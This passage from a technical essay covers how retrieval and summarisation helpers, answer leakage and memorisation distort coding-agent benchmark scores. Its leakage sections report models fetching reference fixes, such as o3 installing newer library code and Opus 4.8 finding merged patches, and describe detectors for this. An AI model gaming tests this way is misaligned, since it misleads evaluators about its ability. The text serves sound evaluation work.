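B: 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.70

B leads by 19 points although it is no better at fixing bugs. The size of its lead depends on the summariser:

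| Probability that the summary keeps the detail | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 points |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 5 points |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 19 points |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 34 points |

Noticing that something is missing is a skill, and a programmer whose tool writes poor summaries should prefer B. But the scores don't measure repair skill, and a better summariser would close most of the gap.

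The summariser can also reverse a ranking. If A fixed bugs with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8, it would score 90 percent to the other model's 80 percent with perfect summaries, but 58 percent to the other model's 70 percent with this summariser. A would score higher only if the summariser kept the detail more than 82 percent of the time.

Long runs make the losses worse. If each new summary incorporates the previous one and keeps a given detail with probability 0.9, the detail survives five summaries with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

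When each model writes its own summaries, *k* also varies between models. If A's summaries keep the detail with probability 0.9 and B's with probability 0.6, A scores 73 percent and B scores 70 percent. A's careful summaries make up for its failure to look again, so the final scores show neither trait.

### Changing only the summariser

Wong and colleagues tested whether the choice of summariser affects the result. The main model was always Claude Sonnet 4, and the summaries came from either the same model or the much weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku solves 40.6 percent of SWE-bench tasks by itself, compared with 72.7 percent for Sonnet. The researchers kept the format of the summaries fixed and their length and frequency roughly equal. They then chose 50 long tasks from SWE-bench Pro in which the scaffold had called the summariser at least once.

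The agent resolved 22 of the 50 tasks (44 percent) with Haiku's summaries and 26 (52 percent) with Sonnet's. The difference of 8 percentage points has a standard error of about 10 if the two sets of runs are independent, so it is too small to support Wong and colleagues' claim that it "directly demonstrates" the value of better summaries.

Both conditions used the same tasks, so a paired test could be more sensitive. McNemar's test uses only the tasks that one condition solved and the other didn't. The evidence for Sonnet would be strongest if it solved every task Haiku did and four more. If the summariser made no difference, each of those four tasks would be equally likely to favour either condition, and all four would favour the same one with probability 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125. Any other pattern with totals of 22 and 26 gives weaker evidence. The result is therefore not distinguishable from chance,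 but it doesn't rule out a large effect.

The two summaries that Wong and colleagues print make it plausible that the choice of helper affects the main model's results. They come from a task in Teleport, a program for secure access to servers. Sonnet's summary lists three requirements: commands should return errors instead of exiting, tests should be able to substitute a mock login, and services should use addresses assigned at run time. Haiku's summary gives only the first as a requirement and doesn't mention the addresses. A main model that relied on Haiku's summary could finish the error handling and stop. However, this is only one example, and it was chosen to show the difference.

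In their other experiments, Wong and colleagues used the main model as its own summariser, which they say keeps the comparison controlled. That is true when two scaffolds run the same model, but when they compare models, the summariser changes too. Their scaffold scored 45.5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.7 percent with Sonnet 4.5, and some of that gain could come from better summaries.

*What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) found no difference at all between a strong and a weak summariser. The study covered 15 classes (units of related code) from three Python projects, with three questions about each class's behaviour based on its tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered all 45 questions several times, each time with a different description of the code. A model from another developer graded the answers.

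| What the model received | Average length (tokens) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 1,124 | 27 of 45 |
| Signatures and documentation comments | 212 | 6 of 45 |
| Summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 165 | 4 of 45 |
| Summary by a model with 3 billion parameters | 180 | 4 of 45 |

With each summariser, the model answered 23 questions correctly from the source but not from the summary, and none the other way round. Chance can't explain this gap. Sam-Bodden concludes that the loss comes from replacing code with prose rather than from any lack of skill in the summariser.

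This result is compatible with a real advantage for Sonnet in the Confucius experiment, because the two studies summarised different things. Sam-Bodden's summaries had to describe code in about 180 tokens, which is rarely enough to include exact behaviour, such as what a function returns for an empty list, however capable the model. The Confucius summaries recorded the progress of a task. The requirements and the next step fit into a few hundred words, so a better model has more chance of keeping them.

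The setups also differed in whether the main model could recover from a vague summary. In the Confucius scaffold it could reopen the file, while Sam-Bodden's model had only the text it was given. In the terms of the example above, *k* was low for both of Sam-Bodden's summarisers and *r* was close to zero, which left little room for one to beat the other. Their equal scores are also imprecise, since 4 correct answers out of 45 gives each summariser a 95 percent interval of 4 to 21 percent.

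The two studies suggest different precautions for evaluators. A scaffold that replaces source code with prose can limit the performance of every model, even if the summariser is excellent. If the scaffold summarises only the history, the choice of summariser may matter, but a test would need many more than 50 tasks to measure an effect of 8 points. Sam-Bodden also found that some outcomes change when the same setup runs twice, so a gap of four tasks is even weaker evidence that the summariser matters.

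### A search subagent and a reversed ranking

Morph sells WarpGrep, a search subagent that runs up to eight searches or reads at once and returns only the passages it selects as relevant. In March 2026, Morph tested version 2 on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro and reported that it added 2.1 to 2.2 points to the score of every model tested. Morph also reported that WarpGrep reduced cost by 15.6 percent and time by 28 percent with Claude Opus 4.6.

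A gain of 2.1 points is about 15 tasks. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference for a single model is up to about 2.6 points, so one gain of this size would be weak evidence. Similar gains for several models are stronger evidence, though Morph had an interest in the outcome and chose which results to publish.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues, citing Morph's data, report that adding one tool, WarpGrep, reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. They don't give the two models' scores. They treat the reversal as a visible interaction, meaning that the scaffold change helped one model more than the other.

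Morph's figures don't fit that explanation. If both models gain 2.1 or 2.2 points, their order can change only if they were already about one task apart. A more likely explanation is that the reversal comes from comparing MiniMax using WarpGrep to Opus without it. Morph advertised the product this way on an earlier page, claiming it can make an open model "outperform the frontier ones". If so, the helper's effect is confounded with the difference between the models, and the reversal would disappear once both had the subagent.

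Other helpers could still benefit some models more than others. In the FastContext results on SWE-bench Pro, the shared small helper added 5 points for GLM-5.1 and 2.5 each for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6. With only 200 tasks, that difference is too small to establish that the helper's benefit depends on the model.

### Summaries that contain the diagnosis

Some helpers draw on earlier tasks as well as the current one. In *SWE Context Bench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents benefit from records of related work. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code on 1,100 tasks and saved the full record of each run. They then gave agents 376 new tasks, each linked to an earlier one through references between issues and pull requests.

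One example from Zhu and colleagues shows how much of a diagnosis a short note can contain. In an earlier Django task, a form's drop-down menu listed the same option twice. The researchers processed the record of that task with two memory programs, Mem0 and LangMem, which both used GPT-4o-mini to extract the important facts. Mem0's note mentions that limiting a field's choices can produce duplicate options. LangMem's note adds the cause: the filter makes the database join several tables, and the join returns one row for every match, so the same object appears more than once.

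A model that receives the first note knows the symptom but still has to find the cause, while a model that receives the second only has to remove the duplicate rows. Two models might differ greatly in their ability to trace a fault through a database query, and the second note would hide that difference. The same helper model extracted both notes, so a reader couldn't tell from its name alone how much diagnosis it had done. That also depends on its instructions and the format in which it stores facts.

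Zhu and colleagues argue that richer notes lead to better results, but this pair can't confirm it, because they don't report a resolve rate for LangMem. Their main experiment offers more evidence. They gave five agents the closing summary of the most relevant earlier run, chosen with knowledge of how the tasks were related:

| Model | Scaffold | Without summary | With summary | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
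| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex | 22.6% | 23.9% | 1.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 19.7% | 23.4% | 3.7 points |
| MiniMax 2.7 | Claude Code | 19.7% | 22.1% | 2.4 points |
| GLM-5 | Qwen Code | 18.4% | 19.4% | 1.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-plus | Qwen Code | 16.2% | 21.5% | 5.3 points |

GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-plus ran in the same scaffold and received the same summaries, but GLM-5 led by 2.1 points without summaries and trailed by 2.1 with them. Each lead is about eight tasks, and the 4-point swing is roughly the size of its standard error, so the reversal may not recur in a second run. Qwen3.5-plus may depend more on an outside diagnosis, or it may have been lucky in one of the two conditions. Some of the new tasks also come from the same pull request as the earlier task, so a summary could describe the fix itself.

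A summary can also help by leaving out misleading detail. On a subset of 99 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 26 without any record, 27 with the full record of the most relevant earlier run and 34 with only the summary of that run. The full records averaged about 25,600 tokens and the summaries 217. Zhu and colleagues note that the records contain errors and abandoned attempts, which can mislead a model that follows them. When the agent had to choose among the summaries itself, it resolved only 22 tasks. This suggests that picking the right summary matters at least as much as having summaries, so a helper that picks the summary does an important part of the agent's work.

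### Habits carried over in the text

The text that one model passes to another contains the first model's way of working as well as its findings. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when one model takes over from another partway through a series of related tasks. The tasks were shopping, travel planning and web search, not coding. The new model received the old one's history, including its reasoning and tool calls.

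The new model tended to adopt the old one's habits. On the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-4B normally wrote short product queries, but it wrote more detailed ones after receiving the history of the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The larger model mentioned the budget and checked its work less often after receiving the smaller model's history.

Choi and colleagues measured such changes with a ratio. Let *v*(X) be the average of some habit, such as words per query, when model X works from its own history, and let *v*(X→Y) be the average for model Y after it takes over from X. The shift is

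[*v*(X→Y) − *v*(Y)] / [*v*(X) − *v*(Y)]

If Y normally writes 4 words per query, X writes 10, and Y writes 8 after taking over from X, the shift is 4/6, or 0.67. The shift would be 0 if Y still wrote 4 words per query and 1 if it wrote 10.

Models also usually succeeded more often after taking over from a stronger model and less often after taking over from a weaker one. The pattern remained when Choi and colleagues compared only runs in which the earlier tasks had the same outcomes, so those outcomes don't fully explain it.

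They then tried two ways to pass on less of the old model's behaviour. One removed its reasoning from the history, and the other replaced each earlier task with a summary. The table gives the average share of later tasks completed:

| Change of model | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6% | 38.2% | 43.8% |
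| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6% | 12.5% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2% | 15.1% | 16.9% |

Summaries helped the stronger models, apparently by hiding the weaker model's habits. The weaker model did best with the full history, which gave it good examples to follow as well as more information. Choi and colleagues cite a study of coding agents by Ganz and colleagues in which the best way to pass on a history likewise depended on whether the stronger or the weaker model took over.

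If a search helper in a coding scaffold has the same influence, returning its full transcript could lead every model to imitate the helper's way of working, raising the scores of weaker models and lowering those of stronger ones, which would narrow the gap between them. Returning a list of files and line numbers would give the models much less to imitate.

The same problem affects the replay experiment described earlier, in which an evaluator gives model B the context that model A found. If the replayed text includes A's reasoning and commands, B may copy A's methods as well as use the code A found. To measure only the effect of A's search, the evaluator should pass on just the retrieved code, in a neutral format that is the same for both models.

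## How a helper can put the answer into the context

A helper that works out the fault from the unrepaired code does part of the task, but it uses only information that the model could also have used. Answer leakage, by contrast, happens when information about the solution reaches the model by a route the evaluator meant to exclude, such as a web page showing the official fix. The score then depends partly on access to a known answer.

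A retrieval helper can leak the answer by four routes:

| Route | Example from the Django task | Does blocking the web and later project history stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The index includes the solution | The helper searches a current copy of Django, where `backends.py` already has the two added lines | Yes, if the block covers the helper |
| The selection depends on the reference patch | The evaluator supplies only the few lines around the edit | No |
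| The helper remembers the benchmark or the repository | A search model trained on this issue names `backends.py` without reading any code | No |
| The summary contains the fix | A search subagent reads the merged pull request and reports that the function should return early | Only if the subagent couldn't reach or remember the fix |

With oracle context, the evaluator deliberately uses the reference patch. This is a legitimate control if the evaluator labels it as such, but it becomes a leak if they present the result as ordinary search.

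Text written by people who know the patch can leak the answer in the same way. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro and classed 22 of them mainly as giving away details of the solution or the tests. One original instruction was to update the error handling around a particular call in the `decrypt` function. The revised version describes only which error the application should raise. An evaluator could apply the same rule to a helper's notes, allowing them to describe the required behaviour but not the official way of achieving it.

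### Search-time contamination

The first measurements of leakage through search came from research agents, which answer questions by searching the web. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three agents from the search company Perplexity on three public sets of questions and checked the logs for copies of those questions on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The agents retrieved a copy with the correct answers for about 1 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, 2 to 4 percent in GPQA, and about 3.4 percent in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert questions. In some logs, the agent discarded its own calculation and used the answer it had found.

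On HLE, the agents did better on questions with a leaked answer, but those questions might have been easier. To test this, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy fell by roughly 15 points. Only about 3.4% of HLE questions were affected, so the effect on the whole HLE score is about 0.034 × 15 = 0.5 points.

Answers may also come from sources other than Hugging Face. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA also fell when the agents could use only pages from before each benchmark's release, though some of that drop may come from losing legitimate information published later.

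In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied medical questions, many of which circulate on exam-preparation sites. They distinguished pages that only identify the benchmark, pages that contain the question without the answer, and pages that contain both. Only the last kind consistently helped the agent. On the MedQA benchmark, the agent's current answer was correct in 8 percent of cases before it found such a page and in 90 percent afterwards. On two of the six benchmarks, the agent did worse on questions where its search results merely pointed to benchmark material. Counting suspicious web addresses therefore doesn't measure how much a leak helps.

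The rate of leakage also varied greatly between products. Wang and colleagues checked three commercial agents on the same 100 MedQA questions:

| Agent | Score without search | Score with search | Questions whose answer was on a visited page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 97% | 99% | 60% |
| Step Deep Research | 92% | 93% | 9% |
| Valyu Deep Research | not available | 87% | 0% |

Searching a restricted collection prevents leakage only if the answers aren't in it. Valyu seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, an index of medical papers, instead of the general web. Its leakage rate was still 78 percent on PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed articles.

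### Fixes that are already public

Coding benchmarks have the same weakness, because most of their tasks come from bugs whose fixes are already public. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own evaluation logs for cheating. Its agents had internet access during SWE-bench Verified so they could install software. OpenAI's o3 solved two of the 498 tasks after reading a newer version of the code, and CAISI found no such cases for the other four models. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI found that GPT-5 had taken three solutions from online walkthroughs and o3 had taken one.

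In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a 2026 audit by Cursor in which a language model reviewed 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model classified 63 percent of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. In 57 percent of all runs, the agent found the merged change or the repaired file on the web, and in 9 percent it found the fix in the project history supplied with the task.

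The two audits used different models, benchmarks and detectors, so the increase can't be attributed to changed behaviour alone. Cursor's copies of the tasks also predated a SWE-bench update that removes later history. Attempts to retrieve the fix became more common when Cursor's prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The drop is much smaller than the 63 percent figure might suggest, because the model could solve many of the same tasks without the fix. Dan and colleagues report a similar pattern for a frontier model that copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of them. The other 114 amount to almost 16 percentage points on a 731-task benchmark.

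Some of those 114 failures could be ordinary variation between runs. Dan and colleagues cite a parallel revision of the benchmark in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. If chance were the only cause, the two numbers would be about equal.

### Helpers that remember the repository

A helper can also leak information it learned in training. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the issue text and the project name, and asked them to name a file that needed changing. The projects in Verified have 764 Python files on average, yet o3 named a correct one for 76 percent of the tasks. On issues that contained no file path or import statement, the best result was still 70 percent.

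Models can guess some paths without having memorised them, because projects follow conventions. A login fault in Django, for example, is likely to be somewhere under `auth`. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, such as NumPy and PyTorch, and found a best accuracy of 53 percent. The 23-point difference is a rough estimate of how much memorisation adds to accuracy, although the faults in those projects may also be harder to locate.

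In a test for memorised code, Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6 percent of the Verified tasks when given only the lines before an edit. A search helper built on such a model could do very well on Verified and much worse on a company's private code.

Training a helper for search can strengthen this effect. *Repository-Aware File Path Retrieval via Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) describes models trained to list the relevant files when given a question about a project. On small projects, the list was exactly right for up to 92 percent of test questions. According to the paper, such a model can also memorise which files go with a question that appears in its training data.

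A helper can learn about a project from its training data even when that data excludes the test issues. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) tested a file-ranking model based on Qwen2.5-14B on 300 tasks. The data used to adapt the model for ranking included none of these tasks but came from the same 12 projects. The model found the right file in 62.3 percent of tasks with the original file paths and in 42.0 percent with renamed paths. Part of this drop comes from losing legitimate clues, because a path such as `auth/backends.py` describes what the file does. On Verified, 384 of the 500 tasks overlapped with the model's training data, so the paper treats those results only as a secondary check.

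Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised whole repositories while preserving their behaviour. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, changed the order of definitions and rewrote the code near the fault. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. They then ran four models in mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Original repository | Disguised repository |
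|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 300 tasks | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini tasks were the 300 with the strongest signs of memorisation. In each of the other three models, renaming alone caused more than half of the drop. It also caused nearly all of the extra actions in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.1, but less than half of them in GPT-5.4-mini. In the two models whose behaviour Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, more than 80 percent of the extra actions were for finding and reading code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

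New names could simply make code harder to understand. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model's resolve rate stayed at 17.3 percent. This supports the memory explanation only weakly. The model lost about a quarter of its successes on Verified, but the same proportional loss on the newer tasks would be only four or five tasks, which random variation could mask.

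A helper can also look better than it is when the model under test has memorised the patch. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 30 Verified tasks that leading agents failed even though the models had probably seen the patch in training. In 16 of them, the agent hadn't found the faulty code. If a helper had pointed to it, the model might have recalled the patch, and the helper would have received credit for the repair. But memorised file locations also make search look less useful, so the net effect of memorisation could be to raise or lower a helper's measured benefit.

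### Why a leak common to all models still distorts

It might seem that a leak does no harm to a comparison if every model has it. Suppose that a model would solve a share *p* of the tasks without a leak, and that the leak solves a share *L* of the tasks for every model. If the leaked tasks are as difficult as the rest, the reported score is

score = *L* + (1 − *L*)*p*

The gap between two models is then (1 − *L*) times its true size. If the leak solves 20 percent of tasks, a true gap of 30 points shrinks to 24:

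| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Stronger model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 0.30 | 0.60 | 30 points |
| Leak solves 20% of tasks for both | 0.44 | 0.68 | 24 points |
| Leak solves 60% for the weaker model and 20% for the stronger | 0.72 | 0.68 | −4 points |

A leak shared by all the models preserves their ranking but makes them look more alike, so an evaluator needs more tasks to distinguish them. It also makes progress look smaller. The stronger model solves twice as many tasks as the weaker one without the leak, but only 1.5 times as many with it. The weaker model fails 1.75 times as often in both cases, because each model's failure rate is (1 − *L*)(1 − *p*) and *L* is the same for both.

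The formula also explains why frequent leakage can have little effect on a high score. For Gemini Deep Research on MedQA, *L* = 0.60 and *p* = 0.97 give 0.99, the score Wang and colleagues measured. For Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, *L* is 0.55 (63 percent of the 87.1 percent score). With the restricted score of 0.73 as *p*, the formula predicts 0.88, close to the actual 0.871. The match is only approximate evidence for the formula, which assumes that a retrieved fix always passes.

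In the last row of the table, the weaker model uses the leak more often and comes out ahead. Cursor's results for SWE-bench Multilingual contain a reversal of this kind. The table shows five of the 18 configurations that Jain lists:

| Model and effort setting | Standard setup | Restricted setup | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 points |
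| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 points |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 points |

Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, leads Opus 4.6 by almost 3 points in the standard setup and trails it by more than 4 in the restricted one. With 300 tasks, chance could explain part of this reversal, but not the difference on SWE-bench Pro, where Composer lost 20.7 points and Opus 4.6 lost less than one.

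The restricted setup also blocks legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation. This probably matters little on these tasks, since Opus 4.6 scored almost as well under the restrictions, although other models may rely on documentation more. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark, so it has an interest in showing that public ones are unreliable. But it also published a result that makes its own model look worse, which makes the audit more credible.

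When agents differ in scaffold as well as model, a reversal in their ranking doesn't show which was responsible. Superconductor, a company that ranks coding agents, blocked access to later project history and reran the affected agents. Grok 4.5 in Cursor at the extra-high setting fell from first to eighth, and GPT-5.4 in Codex, which had no contaminated runs, moved into first.

A helper can also look useful only because it leaks answers. If a model solves half of the tasks by itself, a helper that leaks the answers to 4 percent of all tasks and is otherwise useless raises the score by 2 points.

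### Restricting the index to the past

The most direct safeguard is to build each task's search index from the code snapshot the agent receives. A single index of the current repository, shared by all of a project's tasks, would contain the fix for nearly all of them. The evaluator also has to remove repository history from after the snapshot and control network access.

These controls are easy to leave incomplete. Cursor's restricted setup still allows connections to package registries so that agents can install software. In CAISI's runs, o3 used a package manager to install the latest version of a library and read the repaired source code. Dan and colleagues therefore allow connections only to the model during a run, and also disable web tools that the scaffold runs outside the agent's container. An evaluator has to treat a hosted search helper the same way, because a network block on the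 container doesn't affect a program running on another company's servers.

Filtering web pages by date is less reliable. Han and colleagues note that Perplexity's filter depends on each page's recorded date, and some pages have none.

One of the AI company Poolside's models suddenly improved on SWE-bench Pro but not on other benchmarks. According to Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the agent had found reference solutions in the project history. Removing that history closed only the shallowest of several leaks. Controls on the index also don't affect what a helper or a model memorised in training, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge for their own setup.

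### Comparing the returned text with the patch

An evaluator can also check whether the helper's output contains the solution. A simple measure counts the lines that the reference patch adds, leaving out any that already appear in the issue or the old code:

overlap = new patch lines in the helper's output / all new patch lines

In the Django task, one of the two added lines is just `return`, which appears throughout the old code. Only the other line counts, so the overlap is either 0 or 1.

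Leaving out text from the issue is important because many issues already contain the fix, and a helper that repeats them adds no new leak. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from one agent, in which the issue description included the complete solution in 32.67 percent of cases.

This measure misses paraphrases. "Return early when there is no username" has no line in common with the patch but gives away half of the fix. A language model can look for the same meaning in different words. Wang and colleagues used one this way to find leaked medical answers. On one benchmark, every leak it flagged was real, but it found only 83 percent of those that human reviewers identified. Overlap also doesn't show how the helper got the text, since a capable helper might have worked out the same line from the old code.

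### Testing the helper's memory

An evaluator can test what a helper has memorized by running it by itself on the issue text, without access to the repository, as Liang and colleagues did with their models. If the helper still names the right files much more often than it does for comparable projects outside the benchmark, it has probably memorized them. This test misses anything the helper would recall only after seeing the code. Disguising the repository can expose some of that memorization, but it also removes names that a good search would legitimately use.

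Another check is to compare tasks from before and after the helper's training cutoff. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) did this with Stack Overflow questions about Java projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did worse on questions posted after their cutoffs, and many of their high-scoring answers reproduced Stack Overflow answers word for word.

Newer tasks may also be harder, so the evaluator should run both groups with and without the helper. Suppose the helper raises the resolve rate from 50 to 60 percent on older tasks and from 45 to 48 percent on newer ones. The lower rate without the helper suggests that the newer tasks are harder, but the helper also adds only 3 points on them, compared with 10 on the older tasks. That 7-point difference could come from memory, or the helper could be less useful on harder tasks.

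A date comparison needs many recent tasks, because with 100 tasks each score has a standard error of about 5 points. It also does little to detect leaks during the run. CAISI points out that such leaks can occur even when a benchmark is newer than the model, since the fix may already be online.

### Reading the transcripts

The transcript of a run can show a leak. In CAISI's tool, several reviewer models read the transcript together with the original score and the intended solution. Each rates its confidence from 1 to 10 that the agent cheated in a particular way, and CAISI reports cases with an average rating of at least 5. People checked the successful cases of cheating that CAISI reported, but CAISI warns that the tool may have missed others. Cursor's reviewer saw the task and the run but not whether the patch had passed, so the result couldn't influence its judgment.

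Automated reviewers also raise false alarms. When Dan and colleagues had engineers check possible defects in the SWE-bench Pro tasks, the engineers rejected reports of solution leakage more often than any other type. They rejected 26 such reports and corrected 18 tasks for leakage that they confirmed at least in part.

A search subagent's work is harder to check because the main transcript may contain only its final answer. If the subagent returns "`authenticate()` should return early when the username is missing", the reviewer can't tell whether it read the old code or the merged fix. The scaffold therefore has to save the subagent's queries and the contents of the pages and files it opened. Even a complete log won't show that the fix came from a helper's training data, unless the helper's output mentions this.

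## Experiments that measure what the retrieval helper contributes

After closing off leaks, an evaluator can run the same agent with and without the helper and compare the scores. This measures the helper's total effect, which is enough for a programmer deciding whether to turn it on. The comparison doesn't show why the helper changes the scores, because the helper both lengthens the prompt and adds selected code to it, and either change could affect what the model does.

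### Four arms

To separate these causes, an evaluator adds versions of the experiment, called arms, that differ only in the code the model receives at the start. A full test has four arms: no added code, random code of the same length as the helper's output, the helper's output, and oracle context. In the Django task, the random arm might contain part of the template engine, and the oracle arm would contain `backends.py`.

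| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Random code minus nothing | The effect of extra text, whatever it contains |
| Helper minus random code | The value of the helper's selection |
| Oracle minus helper | How much a better search could still add |
| Helper minus nothing | The total effect of turning the helper on |

Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, ran all four arms in a pilot with 45 tasks. The agent was Codex with GPT-5.5, and its job was to find files, such as the tests affected by a change or the source of a failure. It could list, search and read files in at most 16 tool calls, and then submitted a set of three. The random code never came from a correct file. File F1 combines the precision and recall of the submitted set:

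| Starting context | File F1 | Runs that reached a correct file | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 | 51% | 3.7 |
| Random code | 0.34 | 73% | 8.5 |
| Keyword search | 0.40 | 80% | 6.2 |
| Embedding search | 0.37 | 76% | 5.5 |
| Oracle context | 0.63 | 100% | 4.2 |

With random code, the agent made more than twice as many tool calls and reached a correct file much more often. In the second column, keyword search gained 29 points over supplying nothing and random code gained 22, so most of the keyword search gain can't be attributed to the search itself. The pilot is too small to rank the helpers. Each cell has one run per task, and keyword search improved File F1 on 15 tasks and lowered it on 13.

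The oracle arm sets an upper limit only on the gain from the kind of information it contains. In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave SWE-agent five kinds of correct information, separately and together, on three benchmarks. The tests that expose the bug helped most on all three. The exact edit locations ranked fourth on the two newer benchmarks, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-bench Pro. With all five kinds, the agents solved at least 97 percent of the tasks. An oracle arm that supplies only edit locations therefore shows how much agents could gain from better search, but they could gain more from other kinds of information.

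Li and colleagues also replaced the oracle with a helper model. The helper had 50 steps to collect the information and the main model had 70 to write the patch, for the same total of 120 steps as a single agent. When the same weaker model did both jobs, success rose by at most 4 percent over that model working alone. Most of the gain came from using a stronger model as the helper, so a test of the two-stage design needs an arm where the helper is no stronger than the model under test.

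### Two helpers crossed with two models

The four arms measure a helper's value for one model. To find out whether a change of helper favours one model over another, an evaluator runs models A and B with helpers h₁ and h₂ and calculates the interaction contrast:

(A with h₂ − A with h₁) − (B with h₂ − B with h₁)

Suppose that h₁ is a keyword index and h₂ a search subagent:

| | Keyword index (h₁) | Search subagent (h₂) | Gain |
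|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 58% | 8 points |
| Model B | 53% | 55% | 2 points |

The contrast is 8 − 2 = 6 points. This is also the change in the gap between the models, since A trails by 3 points with the index and leads by 3 with the subagent. If the contrast were zero, the gap would be the same with either helper, and the evaluator could choose the cheaper one.

A contrast is harder to measure precisely than a single score because it combines the errors of four scores. With 500 tasks, independent runs and scores near 50 percent, the standard error is about 2.2 points for each score and about 4.5 points for the contrast, so the 6-point contrast in the example could easily be due to chance.

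*Deep Agentic Search* tests helpers in this way, pairing an embedding index and a search subagent with each of four language models. If each model in such a test serves as its own subagent, the comparison also reflects how well the models search. To exclude that difference, an evaluator has to give all the models the same text.

### Less searching without more repairs

In *Context Has a Price*, Yang, Dong and colleagues gave every model the same package of code for each task. Their helper built the package without using the reference patch. An embedding model ranked the repository's functions against the issue, and the package included the top three in full, the locations of seven more, and related code from a graph of the repository. The package was up to 1,000 lines long, or about 14,000 tokens. The scaffold replaced it with a list of locations at the agent's first edit or at turn 8, whichever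 came first.

The package reduced the number of read and search commands by 18 to 34 percent for every Qwen model and benchmark tested in the study's own minimal agent. Random code of the same length did not reduce the number (+0.68 commands per run), so the reduction came from the relevance of the code. The top three functions alone, at about 1,200 tokens, produced a third to a half of the reduction.

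On a set of SWE-bench tasks, the code in the package beyond the three functions was useful to only one of two models. With Qwen3.6-27B, the three functions saved 3.04 commands per run, and the full package saved another 2.94. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the three functions saved 2.88, and the full package saved only another 0.09. If h₁ is the three functions and h₂ is the full package, the contrast is 2.94 − 0.09 = 2.85 commands. Qwen3-Coder's runs are shorter, so they may have had fewer searches left to eliminate.

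The effect also depended on the scaffold. In mini-SWE-agent, the package reduced reading and searching by only 6 percent. Over the first eight commands, the reduction was a little over one command in both mini-SWE-agent and the minimal agent, but it kept growing in the minimal agent, where runs with the package ended sooner. With Gemma-4-26B, a model from another family, the package did not reduce reading and searching over the whole run.

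Fewer searches didn't lead to more repairs:

| Test | Change in resolve rate |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench tasks outside Verified | −1.9 points |
| Verified, 80 tasks | +3.8 points |
| Verified, 217 tasks not used before | 0.0 points |
| Four Qwen models combined | +2.9 points |
| Oracle edit locations instead of the package | +5.8 points |

On the 80 Verified tasks, the package improved the result on 13 and worsened it on 10, a split that chance could easily produce. The 217 new tasks give the best evidence because Yang, Dong and colleagues specified the test in advance. On those tasks, the package's effect was equivalent to no change, within a margin of 5 points in either direction. The package may still have a small benefit, and another retrieval design may have a larger one. Even the oracle locations didn't produce a statistically clear gain (p = 0.065), so any search helper may have had little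 to add. The package made runs 33 to 42 percent more expensive when cached text cost a tenth of the full price.

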